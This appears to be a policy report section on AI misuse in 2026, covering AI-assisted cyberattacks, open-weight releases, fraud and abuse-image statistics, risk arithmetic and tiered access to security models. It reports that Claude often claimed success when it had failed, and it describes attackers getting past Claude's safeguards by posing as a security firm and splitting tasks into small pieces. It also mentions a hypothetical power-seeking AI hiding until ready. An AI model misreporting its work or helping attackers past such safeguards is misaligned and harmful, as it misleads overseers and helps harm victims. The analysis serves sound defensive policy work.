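On 22 June 2026, days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such capabilities from people who would misuse them.

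Criminals already had easy ways to break in, so any uplift from AI adds to a high baseline. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025) says most breaches began with stolen or guessed passwords, and a third of incidents came from neglected weaknesses such as unpatched web servers.

The table lists the main open-weight releases alongside attacks in which AI reportedly did much of the work. It starts with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best closed models of its time.

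| Date | Release or attack | Model the attackers used | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *Release of DeepSeek-R1* | – | – |
| Reported August 2025 | Extortion by one hacker | Claude | At least 17 companies extorted |
| September 2025 | Espionage against about 30 organisations | Claude | Data stolen from a few |
| April 2026 | *Release of Kimi K2.6* | – | – |
| May 2026 | One person's attacks on over 460 targets | DeepSeek, for the automated part | Data taken from 3 organisations and commands run on 11 systems, all by hand |
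| June 2026 | *Release of GLM-5.2* | – | – |
| July 2026 | *Release of Kimi K3* | – | – |
| Reported August 2026 | Russian-speaking extortionists | Not reported; they used the coding tool Cursor | Seven organisations breached |
| Late August 2026 | *Release of GLM-5.3* | – | – |
| Reported September 2026 | A spree by AI agents | Not reported | 25 companies breached, at least 600,000 card records stolen |
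| From 25 September 2026 | One criminal's attacks on over 1,200 websites | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code | Over 100 companies' sites breached; theft not established |
| September and October 2026 | Chinese state-aligned group | Not reported | Control of cloud systems at several organisations; a backup service shut down |

Attackers had capable open models to choose from by the summer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms rated GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at finding flaws and investigating incidents, and Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI releases, thought Kimi K3 could compete with the best closed models. But Claude, a closed model, appears in three of the seven attacks, and none of the table's sources establishes that an attacker ran downloaded weights.

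Anthropic discovered both 2025 attacks by monitoring its own service. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) describes how the extortionist used Claude to choose which data to collect and to write the threats. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reports that the spies got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm and splitting the attack into small tasks. Anthropic believed this was the first large-scale attack to run without much human help. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Claude often reported success when it had failed, which may be one reason so few of the 30 attempts worked.

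### A failed robot and a successful human

The best-documented case with an open-weight model was reported by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A self-described security researcher in Zhuhai, China, gave a DeepSeek agent a task and let it work alone. The agent looked up published flaws, downloaded attack code that others had posted, and searched for machines to try it on. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, which was running on 25,209 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The attack could not work on any of the three because it needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and they had none.

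The same person, exploiting other flaws by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowly failed and would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. That is plausible, though Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this attacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own service, which could have refused them. OpenAI's service did refuse, and OpenAI disabled an account that it links to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that the attacker chose the most permissive model available. The case is therefore evidence that attackers move to whichever provider checks least, but not that they needed open weights, which can't be withdrawn once released.

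### One hacker, more than 100 companies

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking criminal use AI agents to attack e-commerce sites. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, says the hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and left the rest to the agents. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into more than 100. Fagerland estimated that the computing cost $5,000, or about $4 per site tried and $50 per site breached.

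A typical success took around 23 hours. At that rate, a hundred successes alone would have kept four or five agents running day and night for three weeks. A skilled person could have done the same work on one site, but not on 1,200.

The harm from the breaches is less clear than their number. Deere, the farm equipment maker, found no sign that the agents had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had reached a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins, an engine maker, was still investigating a site that a supplier runs. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took.

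In one break-in, the agents went beyond published flaws. After failing against a large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and identified a subtle weakness in how it handled data. This break-in comes closest to Saxe's prediction that attackers would use AI to find unknown flaws and build their own exploits, but Saxe had open-weight models in mind, and this hacker seems to have also used Claude Code.

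### Fast guessing and stolen credentials

Microsoft's report of 21 October describes Storm-0940, a group that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation (Singh, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, 2026). The group used ARTEX, a free tool whose AI agents carry out a break-in from first scan to data theft. Microsoft, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), describes ARTEX as able to use any AI model, so knowing that the group used ARTEX doesn't reveal which model it used.

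IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in one part of the campaign, between 10 and 14 October, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 failed attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, and never got in. Ordinary scripts could guess that fast long before AI agents existed.

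Storm-0940 got in with stolen credentials for a backup service run by ConnectWise, a company that serves IT providers. The service's customers had given it access to their Microsoft accounts, so Storm-0940 could enter as a trusted application. In several cases it had high-level control of an organisation's cloud systems within three hours. AI may have helped it move quickly from one customer to the next. Microsoft said that the campaign had targeted hundreds of organisations, that most attempts had failed, and that a successful login didn't prove theft.

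The clearest damage was to the backup service, which ConnectWise shut down and was still restoring on 25 October. ConnectWise saw no sign that anyone had tampered with the backups. But an organisation that can't reach its backups is less able to recover from the next attack, so a break-in at a backup service weakens containment for everyone who depends on it.

### Japan, South Korea and other people's models

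In the same weeks, AI agents drove an attack on 16 South Korean banks and investment companies, according to Hindustan Times. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, links a wider wave of attacks in South Korea and Japan to AI, which lowers the skill attackers need and lets them attack many targets at once. The head of a Japanese security company, quoted in the center's newsletter, compares the attacks to carpet bombing. Neither account names a model or gives total losses.

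An interviewee in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai blames open-weight models in general, which attackers can retrain into weapons, and warns against singling out Chinese ones. This explanation fits the timing, but it is based on what attackers could do. Finding a retrained model on a criminal's server would be much stronger evidence.

The newsletter also mentions speculation that AI helped someone attack refrigerators in French supermarkets. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working exploits for the same equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. That makes AI's involvement more plausible, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

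Some criminals avoid paying for computing by hijacking other people's AI services. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that attackers who took the decoy for a real model sent it complete instructions for an agent that would find targets, steal databases and install software that mines cryptocurrency, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, most of them from people looking for open models or trying stolen keys.

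Open weights can thus contribute to misuse indirectly. A company can download a model for honest purposes but leave the server open to the internet, giving attackers access to a model that no developer monitors. Symantec's decoy ran nothing, however, so this case is evidence of an attempt but not of a victim.

### Why people called it Black October

Several of these reports came out in the week of 19 October, along with emergency fixes for PHP and GitLab, a platform for software developers. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it felt like 1 March 2020 for cybersecurity, just before the Covid lockdowns. Experts and internet users began calling the month "Black October". Daily Dot (2026) traces part of the discussion to a Reddit thread where people listed newly published flaws alongside actual break-ins.

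The Center for AI Safety reports that Google's threat researchers found that the monthly number of published software flaws had doubled during 2026. Microsoft's largest update ever fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude. People who install the update are safer than they were in September, so the number of fixes supports the defensive-diffusion scenario at least as well as the vulnerable-world one. People who don't install it are less safe because of the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation.

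Exploit attempts rose too. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws alone. Attempt counts are the easiest figures to misread, because one agent can try thousands of servers for a few dollars and an attempt on a patched server does nothing.

Counts of breaches are the most useful figures and the scarcest. The cases since August add up to more than 130 companies, not counting victims in South Korea or Japan, or those of Storm-0940. Nobody has published a comparable count for an earlier autumn, so it is unclear how much of this is growth. Some of the breaches were also reported around the same time but happened earlier. One listed in the Reddit thread, at the maker of AOMEI Backupper, took place between April and July. The Five Eyes' warning seems right about attempts and disclosures, but the evidence on damage is too patchy to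 judge whether it is right about that.

### Attempts to make weapons

There is much less public evidence of AI being misused for weapons. Swissinfo mentions recent attempts to develop biological weapons with AI, which Anthropic blocked, but doesn't say who was behind the attempts or how far they had got.

The report's significance depends on those details. Suppose ten of a service's ten million users are plotting an attack, and an automatic filter blocks nine of them along with one in 10,000 of the other users. It would block about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of those blocked would be plotters. If Anthropic's staff investigated each case before calling it an attempt, the share of real plotters could be far higher.

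Someone whom Claude blocks can still download an open-weight model, and no company will count the requests they make to it. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's pre-mortem still treated the first major terrorist attack with AI as a future event.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued with people who expect disaster from open models. In his April 2026 post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that hacking was a more tangible worry than earlier fears about biology. In early October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that if somebody had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents,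 but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

After the news of the following weeks, Lambert returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which quotes the April warnings he had been disputing. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that if such capabilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers would get unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Lambert finds Mowshowitz's version more reasonable.

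Some critics told him that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. He replies that what counts is how the public and the federal government understood the warnings. That is a fair complaint about communication, but it undercuts his earlier claim that his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction, because events can't refute a prediction that people only thought they heard.

He largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it and is no expert in security. He also doubts that "fine" describes an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and he gives more credit to those who had described a new era of instability. He says the chaos has so far been limited to companies that run large digital products. He takes reports that emergency responders are strained as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but responders would also be strained shortly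 before the system failed.

The biggest problem with Lambert's argument is that defenders had a head start before GLM-5.3 was released in August, which a leak in April would have removed. In between, the organisations to which Anthropic had given Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Lambert could answer that many of those flaws were probably still open in September. If so, the quiet September would support his argument, because attackers had the tool and the targets and still did little. Knowing what share of the 10,000 had working, installed fixes by late August would do much to settle this.

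Neither Wiblin nor Lambert said what would count as a disaster. A hundred breached web shops would be a disaster by some standards but not unusual by others. They could have had a more useful debate about a specific outcome, such as whether an attack would close hospitals in several countries for a week.

### How much a quiet period can show

Reports of attacks come late. Unit 42 published its case on 30 July 2026, twelve weeks after the recovered session of 7 May. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and announced it in November. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security firm Hunt.io, describes attacks on targets including an Indonesian ministry. Hunt.io says it told national response teams first and held back publication until 3 September. With delays of two or three months, an attack that used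 GLM-5.3 in September would become public in November or December, after Lambert's count in early October.

Many attacks are never discovered, and those that use downloaded models are the least likely to be. Unit 42 found its attacker only because the agent, responding to a chat message, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attacker's keys, target lists and logs. Fagerland found his case because criminals had left the control pages of their AI tool open to the internet. Suppose ten gangs use closed models and ten run downloaded ones. Developers notice half of the first ten and none of the second, and mistakes expose one in ten of the gangs that developers miss. The public would then hear of five or six gangs with closed models and one with a downloaded model. The small number of downloaded models in the table is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

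Investigators who find an attack may not know who did it. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* considers whether an AI-assisted campaign against Taiwan was the work of a state, a contractor or patriotic hacker close to a state, or somebody posing as one. It leans towards the contractor but can't rule out the state. Only one company had published a technical analysis of the evidence. Finding out which model wrote the commands can be harder than identifying the attacker, because the victim sees only the commands.

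The length of the quiet period matters as well. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

e^(−rt).

GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about two months by 30 October. If they caused an average of one catastrophic hack a year, the chance of none in that time would be 85 percent. At one a month, it would be 14 percent. The absence of a catastrophic hack so far is therefore evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but very weak evidence against predictions of one catastrophe a year. The 22 months since DeepSeek-R1's release are better evidence about the models of early 2025, because at one a year the chance of none in that period would be only 16 percent.

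Whether it makes sense to wait for evidence also depends on the kind of harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that waiting would be foolish with an AI planning to seize power, because it would hide until it was ready. It sees criminals who hack with open models differently, because people already get hacked every day and the cost, perhaps billions of dollars, would be visible. That fits what happened in October, when defenders could see the attacks and respond. A group preparing an engineered disease would have as much reason to hide as that AI, so two years without an outbreak are weaker evidence about biological risk than two years without a catastrophic hack are about software risk.

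## Many small harms or one catastrophe

Vulnerable-world and defensive-diffusion scenarios usually focus on one large event, such as an epidemic or an attack that closes hospitals. Most of the AI misuse that officials record is far more common and harms one person or family at a time, largely through scams and sexual images.

### Fraud and what AI adds to it

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The FBI had not counted these complaints separately before. They made up about 2 percent of the just over a million complaints received that year and 4 percent of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

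KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes how scammers use AI to clone voices and to fake profiles, identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams caused $632 million of the AI-linked losses. Losses from investment scams tend to be large, which probably explains why complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints. The FBI also lists $797.9 million in losses to people posing as government officials and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Those totals include many scams that involved no AI.

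Comparable figures from other countries are scarce. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence on AI-enabled crime comes from incident databases, such as one run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD database's monthly count of reported incidents involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021, but this count doesn't measure money lost. Individual losses can be large, as in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes.

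SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about how often criminals use AI, because victims may not notice it and some are too embarrassed to report a fraud at all. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. But the figure is not a floor for the losses that AI causes, because many of these criminals would have stolen money without it.

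If scammers with AI take m times as much as they would have taken otherwise, AI is responsible for this share of their takings:

1 − 1/m.

Suppose the FBI's count of AI-linked losses, $893 million, is complete and AI raises scammers' takings by a quarter. AI is then responsible for a fifth of that amount, about $180 million, which is less than 1 percent of all reported losses. If the real AI-linked losses are five times the reported ones and AI doubles scammers' takings, it is responsible for about $2.2 billion, or 11 percent. Nobody has measured how much AI raises scammers' takings. Total losses rose by 26 percent in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if there had been no AI-linked fraud the year before, the reported $893 million would account for only a fifth of that increase.

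### Abusive images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14 percent increase over 2024. The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* (2026) reports that videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. The Christian Institute also reports that 65 percent of the AI-generated videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 46 percent of other videos.

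They have since risen again. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Annualized, that is nearly three times the 2025 figure but less than twice the 2024 figure, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year.

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI-generated images made up 1 percent of the 449,298 criminal images the charity recorded in 2025. AI-generated videos made up about 5 percent of the criminal videos, if the total of 63,682 in the charity's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* includes them.

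These images are easier to attribute to AI than fraud is, because they would not exist without it. But the IWF can count only the images its analysts find and recognise as AI-made, and recognising them is getting harder. AI images used to look glossy, but many now look as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. A 1 percent share also doesn't mean 1 percent of the harm, because offenders often make new images of real victims, some of whom the analysts already know from earlier abuse. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps children block intimate images of themselves received 420 reports of pictures that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

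Neither crime needs a frontier model, because people have been able to download image generators and voice-cloning tools for years. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would therefore barely affect today's most common misuse.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. Deaths from epidemics follow this pattern, since one pandemic can kill more people than hundreds of ordinary outbreaks. By contrast, the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

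Suppose a country suffers 1,000 losses of at least $1 million every year, and losses become ten times rarer each time their size goes up tenfold. It then has 100 losses a year of at least $10 million, one of at least $1 billion, and one of at least $1 trillion every thousand years. Because larger losses are rarer in proportion to their size, those between $1 million and $10 million cost as much on average as those between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, about $2.3 billion a year each. But most people would never see a loss from the second group in their lifetime.

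The balance shifts sharply if large losses are a little more or less rare. The shares below leave out losses above $10 trillion.

| Each tenfold increase in size makes losses | A loss of at least $1 trillion happens | Share of average cost from losses of $1–10 million | Share from losses of $1–10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times rarer | Every 16 years | 1% | 50% |
| 10 times rarer | Every 1,000 years | 14% | 14% |
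| 20 times rarer | Every 64,000 years | 50% | 1% |

A few years of records would usually show which row fits the observed losses, because billion-dollar losses happen eight times a year in the first row and once every eight years in the last. Extending the pattern to trillion-dollar losses is much less reliable. A fraud can't take more than its victims can pay, whereas an engineered disease copies itself, so there is no reason to expect fraud records to show how often epidemics happen.

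### Twenty billion dollars a year

Compare a certain loss of $20 billion every year with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that costs $20 trillion. The expected loss is the same, because

0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion.

The first amount is close to the total that Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025, including crimes that didn't involve AI. The second is of the same order as the cost of Covid. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths and ill health as well as lost output.

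A $20 trillion disaster is ten times as bad as the fraud in expectation if its chance is 1 percent a year, and a tenth as bad if its chance is 0.01 percent. Compared with only the $893 million of AI-linked fraud, the disaster is worse in expectation if its yearly chance is above 1 in 22,000. No data can establish the chance that precisely. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 differed by a factor of 200 or more, and most such epidemics would cost far less than $20 trillion.

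Experience can also mislead. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.1 percent, an official would see $600 billion of fraud over 30 years and have a 97 percent chance of never seeing the disaster. The official might reasonably conclude that fraud was the real problem, and would conclude the same if the yearly chance were zero.

Two threats with the same expected loss can differ in how bad they are. A country can pay for $20 billion of fraud out of a year's income, but a disaster may destroy the hospitals and governments needed for the recovery. This is a reason to give the disaster more weight than its expected loss, especially near the scale that Bostrom calls devastation. But fraud victims have already lost their savings, and an expected value in dollars leaves out most of the harm that abusive images do to a child.

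### When small harms add up

Small harms might also cause the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, lesser disruptions slowly weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. This happens because a failure in one system spreads to others that depend on it, the failures make one another worse, and beyond some threshold a little more pressure causes a sudden breakdown.

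Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content makes rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals hijack household devices to attack infrastructure, and AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Citizens trust their governments less because of surveillance. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer know what to believe, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

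Only part of this story is misuse, since companies and governments cause the unemployment and the surveillance. The ending is also weak support for the hypothesis, because losing power on three continents at once would be a catastrophe even in a society with excellent institutions. A better test would be whether the society of 2040 collapses after a small attack that today's society would survive.

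Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more connected. Covid, for example, disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But these connections also help societies recover, as when they carried the virus's genome to vaccine makers around the world.

### Repair and adaptation

The opposing view is that societies learn from steady harms and adapt to them. Banks put chips in payment cards after criminals learned to copy the magnetic strips, and email providers built filters against spam. Governments have begun adapting to AI too. The FBI now counts AI-linked fraud, and Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse images or to distribute such a model.

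A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI misuse adds 5 points of damage to a society each year, and each year the society repairs 20 percent of the damage it already has. The damage levels off at

5 / 0.20 = 25 points.

If collapse begins at 40 points, this society never collapses, however long the misuse continues. If the yearly harm doubles to 10 points, the damage rises toward 50 and passes 40 in the eighth year. If the harm stays at 5 but the society repairs only 10 percent a year, the damage also rises toward 50 but doesn't pass 40 until the sixteenth year. Small harms therefore lead to collapse only if they grow or repair slows down. The feedback loops Kasirzadeh describes could cause both, for instance if so many people fall for scams that the police stop investigating them, which encourages more scams.

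The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for a real society. American fraud losses are still rising, which suggests that repair is not keeping up. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, reports that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60 percent more than the year before. Some of that growth may come from better reporting, and one year's rise doesn't show that losses will never level off.

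Adaptation also depends on detecting the harm. A bank can compare thousands of frauds and find out which warnings work, but it learns nothing from frauds that customers don't report. And practice with frequent harms may not prepare a country for rare ones. Twenty years of fighting fraud would improve its banks but would not provide air filters or a stock of vaccines.

### What counts as a win for defenders

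In the scenario where the volunteers publish their fix first, the extortionists give up on hospitals and return to sending fake invoices. This avoids a catastrophe, but the smaller harms continue. Fake invoices are a form of business email compromise, a type of fraud with $3 billion in reported losses.

The standard of success for defenders also depends on the kind of harm. A bank that stops nine frauds out of ten has done very well, but stopping nine attempted epidemics out of ten could end in disaster, because one successful attempt is enough. In a scenario where small harms accumulate, defenders could fail often and still succeed overall, as long as they repaired the damage faster than it built up.

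Each concern also favours different safeguards. Against fraud, a bank can delay large payments to new recipients or call the customer back on a known number, whatever model the criminal used. Labels marking videos as AI-generated are less effective. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified from 10.7 to 21.6 percent. Against abusive images, developers can remove sexual content from image generators' training data. None of these measures would stop an engineered disease, for which screening DNA orders and restricting the most capable models matter more.

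Kasirzadeh proposes addressing accumulative risk through a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. The sector bodies would probably be useful even if she is wrong about collapse, because they would produce the fraud figures that are now missing.

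### Whether open release looks tolerable

If a new open-weight model increased AI-linked fraud by 5 percent, the added losses would be about $45 million a year on the FBI's figures. The benefits of a model that helps thousands of small businesses could easily outweigh that. But if offenders can adapt an image generator to produce abuse images, few people would accept that harm in exchange for convenience. Small harms can therefore be enough to justify restricting a particular kind of model, even if no catastrophe happens.

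Now suppose the same release raises the yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. The expected cost rises by $2 billion a year, over 40 times the cost of the added fraud. If the release instead helps defenders and lowers the chance to 0.09 percent, the expected cost falls by the same amount. Either change amounts to one disaster in 10,000 years, which nobody could detect by watching what happens after the release. So people who agree about every fraud statistic can still disagree about whether to publish the weights.

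Because open weights cannot be recalled, an open-weight model also adds to accumulating harm for as long as criminals find it useful. A release that looks tolerable now may become intolerable if other harms grow or society repairs damage more slowly.

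## Tiered and differential access as a third path

Tiered access lies between a lockdown, which would leave defenders without the model, and open release, which would give it to attackers and defenders on the same day. Several companies tried tiered access in 2026, so there is now some evidence about how much of a head start it gives defenders.

### How a developer sorts its users

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would sort defenders by how many people depend on them and by whether they can use a powerful model well and protect it from theft. The maker of a phone operating system scores high on both. A water utility may serve many people but have nobody who could run the model. Under the institute's proposal, the utility would benefit indirectly, through its software suppliers or a security firm that runs the model on its behalf.

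An applicant tells the developer what it wants the model for and which employees will use it. The developer checks whether the organisation is genuine, how well it protects its own systems, and who the employees are. If the applicant competes with the developer, an independent body can do these checks. Approved staff log in with physical security keys, and for the most dangerous models they might have to use a terminal in a guarded building. Access can expire when the work is done.

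The developer also has to make one model behave differently for different people. It can use a classifier, a program that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones, and switch part of it off for approved accounts. A member of the public might then get help repairing a software flaw, a vetted researcher could also get a working demonstration of an attack that exploits it, and a company like Microsoft could automate a whole simulated break-in. Since jailbreaks can defeat classifiers, a developer might instead offer defenders a separate model trained to be useful only for software security. Someone who stole that model could still hack with it but would learn little about biological viruses.

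Finally, the developer monitors what approved users do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes identity checks, logs and revocable access for the most capable systems, so that someone is accountable for every use. It also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system for any class of user.

Access to AI for hacking is already tiered. *The Defenders Window*, a report by the security company LRQA, counts roughly 50 firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and thousands of verified defenders in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, with everyone else on public models. According to Pesoli and colleagues, OpenAI's programme has identity checks for individuals, a separate route for companies, and an invitation-only track for researchers who need the fewest restrictions. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which removes certain safeguards for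 security professionals.

### Using the delay

It is probably impossible to keep a dangerous capability from attackers permanently. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so governments can monitor the few companies able to pay it. But the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast, and something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A model that can help a beginner attack the power grid stays dangerous even after more capable models appear.

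Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that even the real nuclear controls involved decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

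Toner therefore treats the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Much of the preparation needs no AI. Governments could tell power grid operators what to expect, plan the recovery from a large attack, screen DNA orders and store protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back a capability for a while, or by recognising it earlier, for instance through uplift trials, so that preparation starts sooner.

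She doesn't promise that this will be enough. AI might advance too quickly, or several threats might arrive together. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Something close to that has since happened with GLM-5.3, whose gains over GLM-5.2 came entirely from further training.

### The 143 days

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reported that partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Apple could use it for defensive work under Project Glasswing. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. That announcement came 129 days after Anthropic's, so a release around 28 August would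 give the partners a head start of about 143 days.

Only the first partners had that long. The table uses the earlier example, in which defenders need 110 days to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed everywhere.

| Defender | Access from | Head start | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners | 7 April | 143 days | 0 |
| IBM | 19 May | 101 days | 9 |
| About 150 organisations added later | 2 June at the earliest | 87 days | 23 |
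| Z.ai's chosen partners | 14 August | 14 days | 96 |
| Everyone else | About 28 August | None | 110 |

The launch partners did a little better than this, since many had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. The table's other figures are rougher, because defenders without Mythos Preview could search with weaker public models in the meantime and repair times vary. With the random times in Commey's model, described earlier, a 143-day head start protects a defender 63 percent of the time.

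Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The first comparable open-weight model came 87 days later, which seems to be sooner than Anthropic expected. One release doesn't disprove a prediction about many developers, but a defender who had planned on six months would have had about half that time.

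### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update doesn't include how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired. Mozilla, which tested the model on Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one release.

Anthropic did publish a repair count for a separate scan of free software. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. The count came only 45 days after the launch, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down.

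On launch day, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the software industry needed the time that restricted access would provide. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have since supported Anthropic on the model's quality, at least for building exploits, but Schneier's complaint about the data was fair.

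Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, gets around part of that problem by using public records to compare Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The Glasswing firms' monthly disclosures of flaws rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra per firm. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most. Repeating the comparison with a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups' disclosure rates were already diverging.

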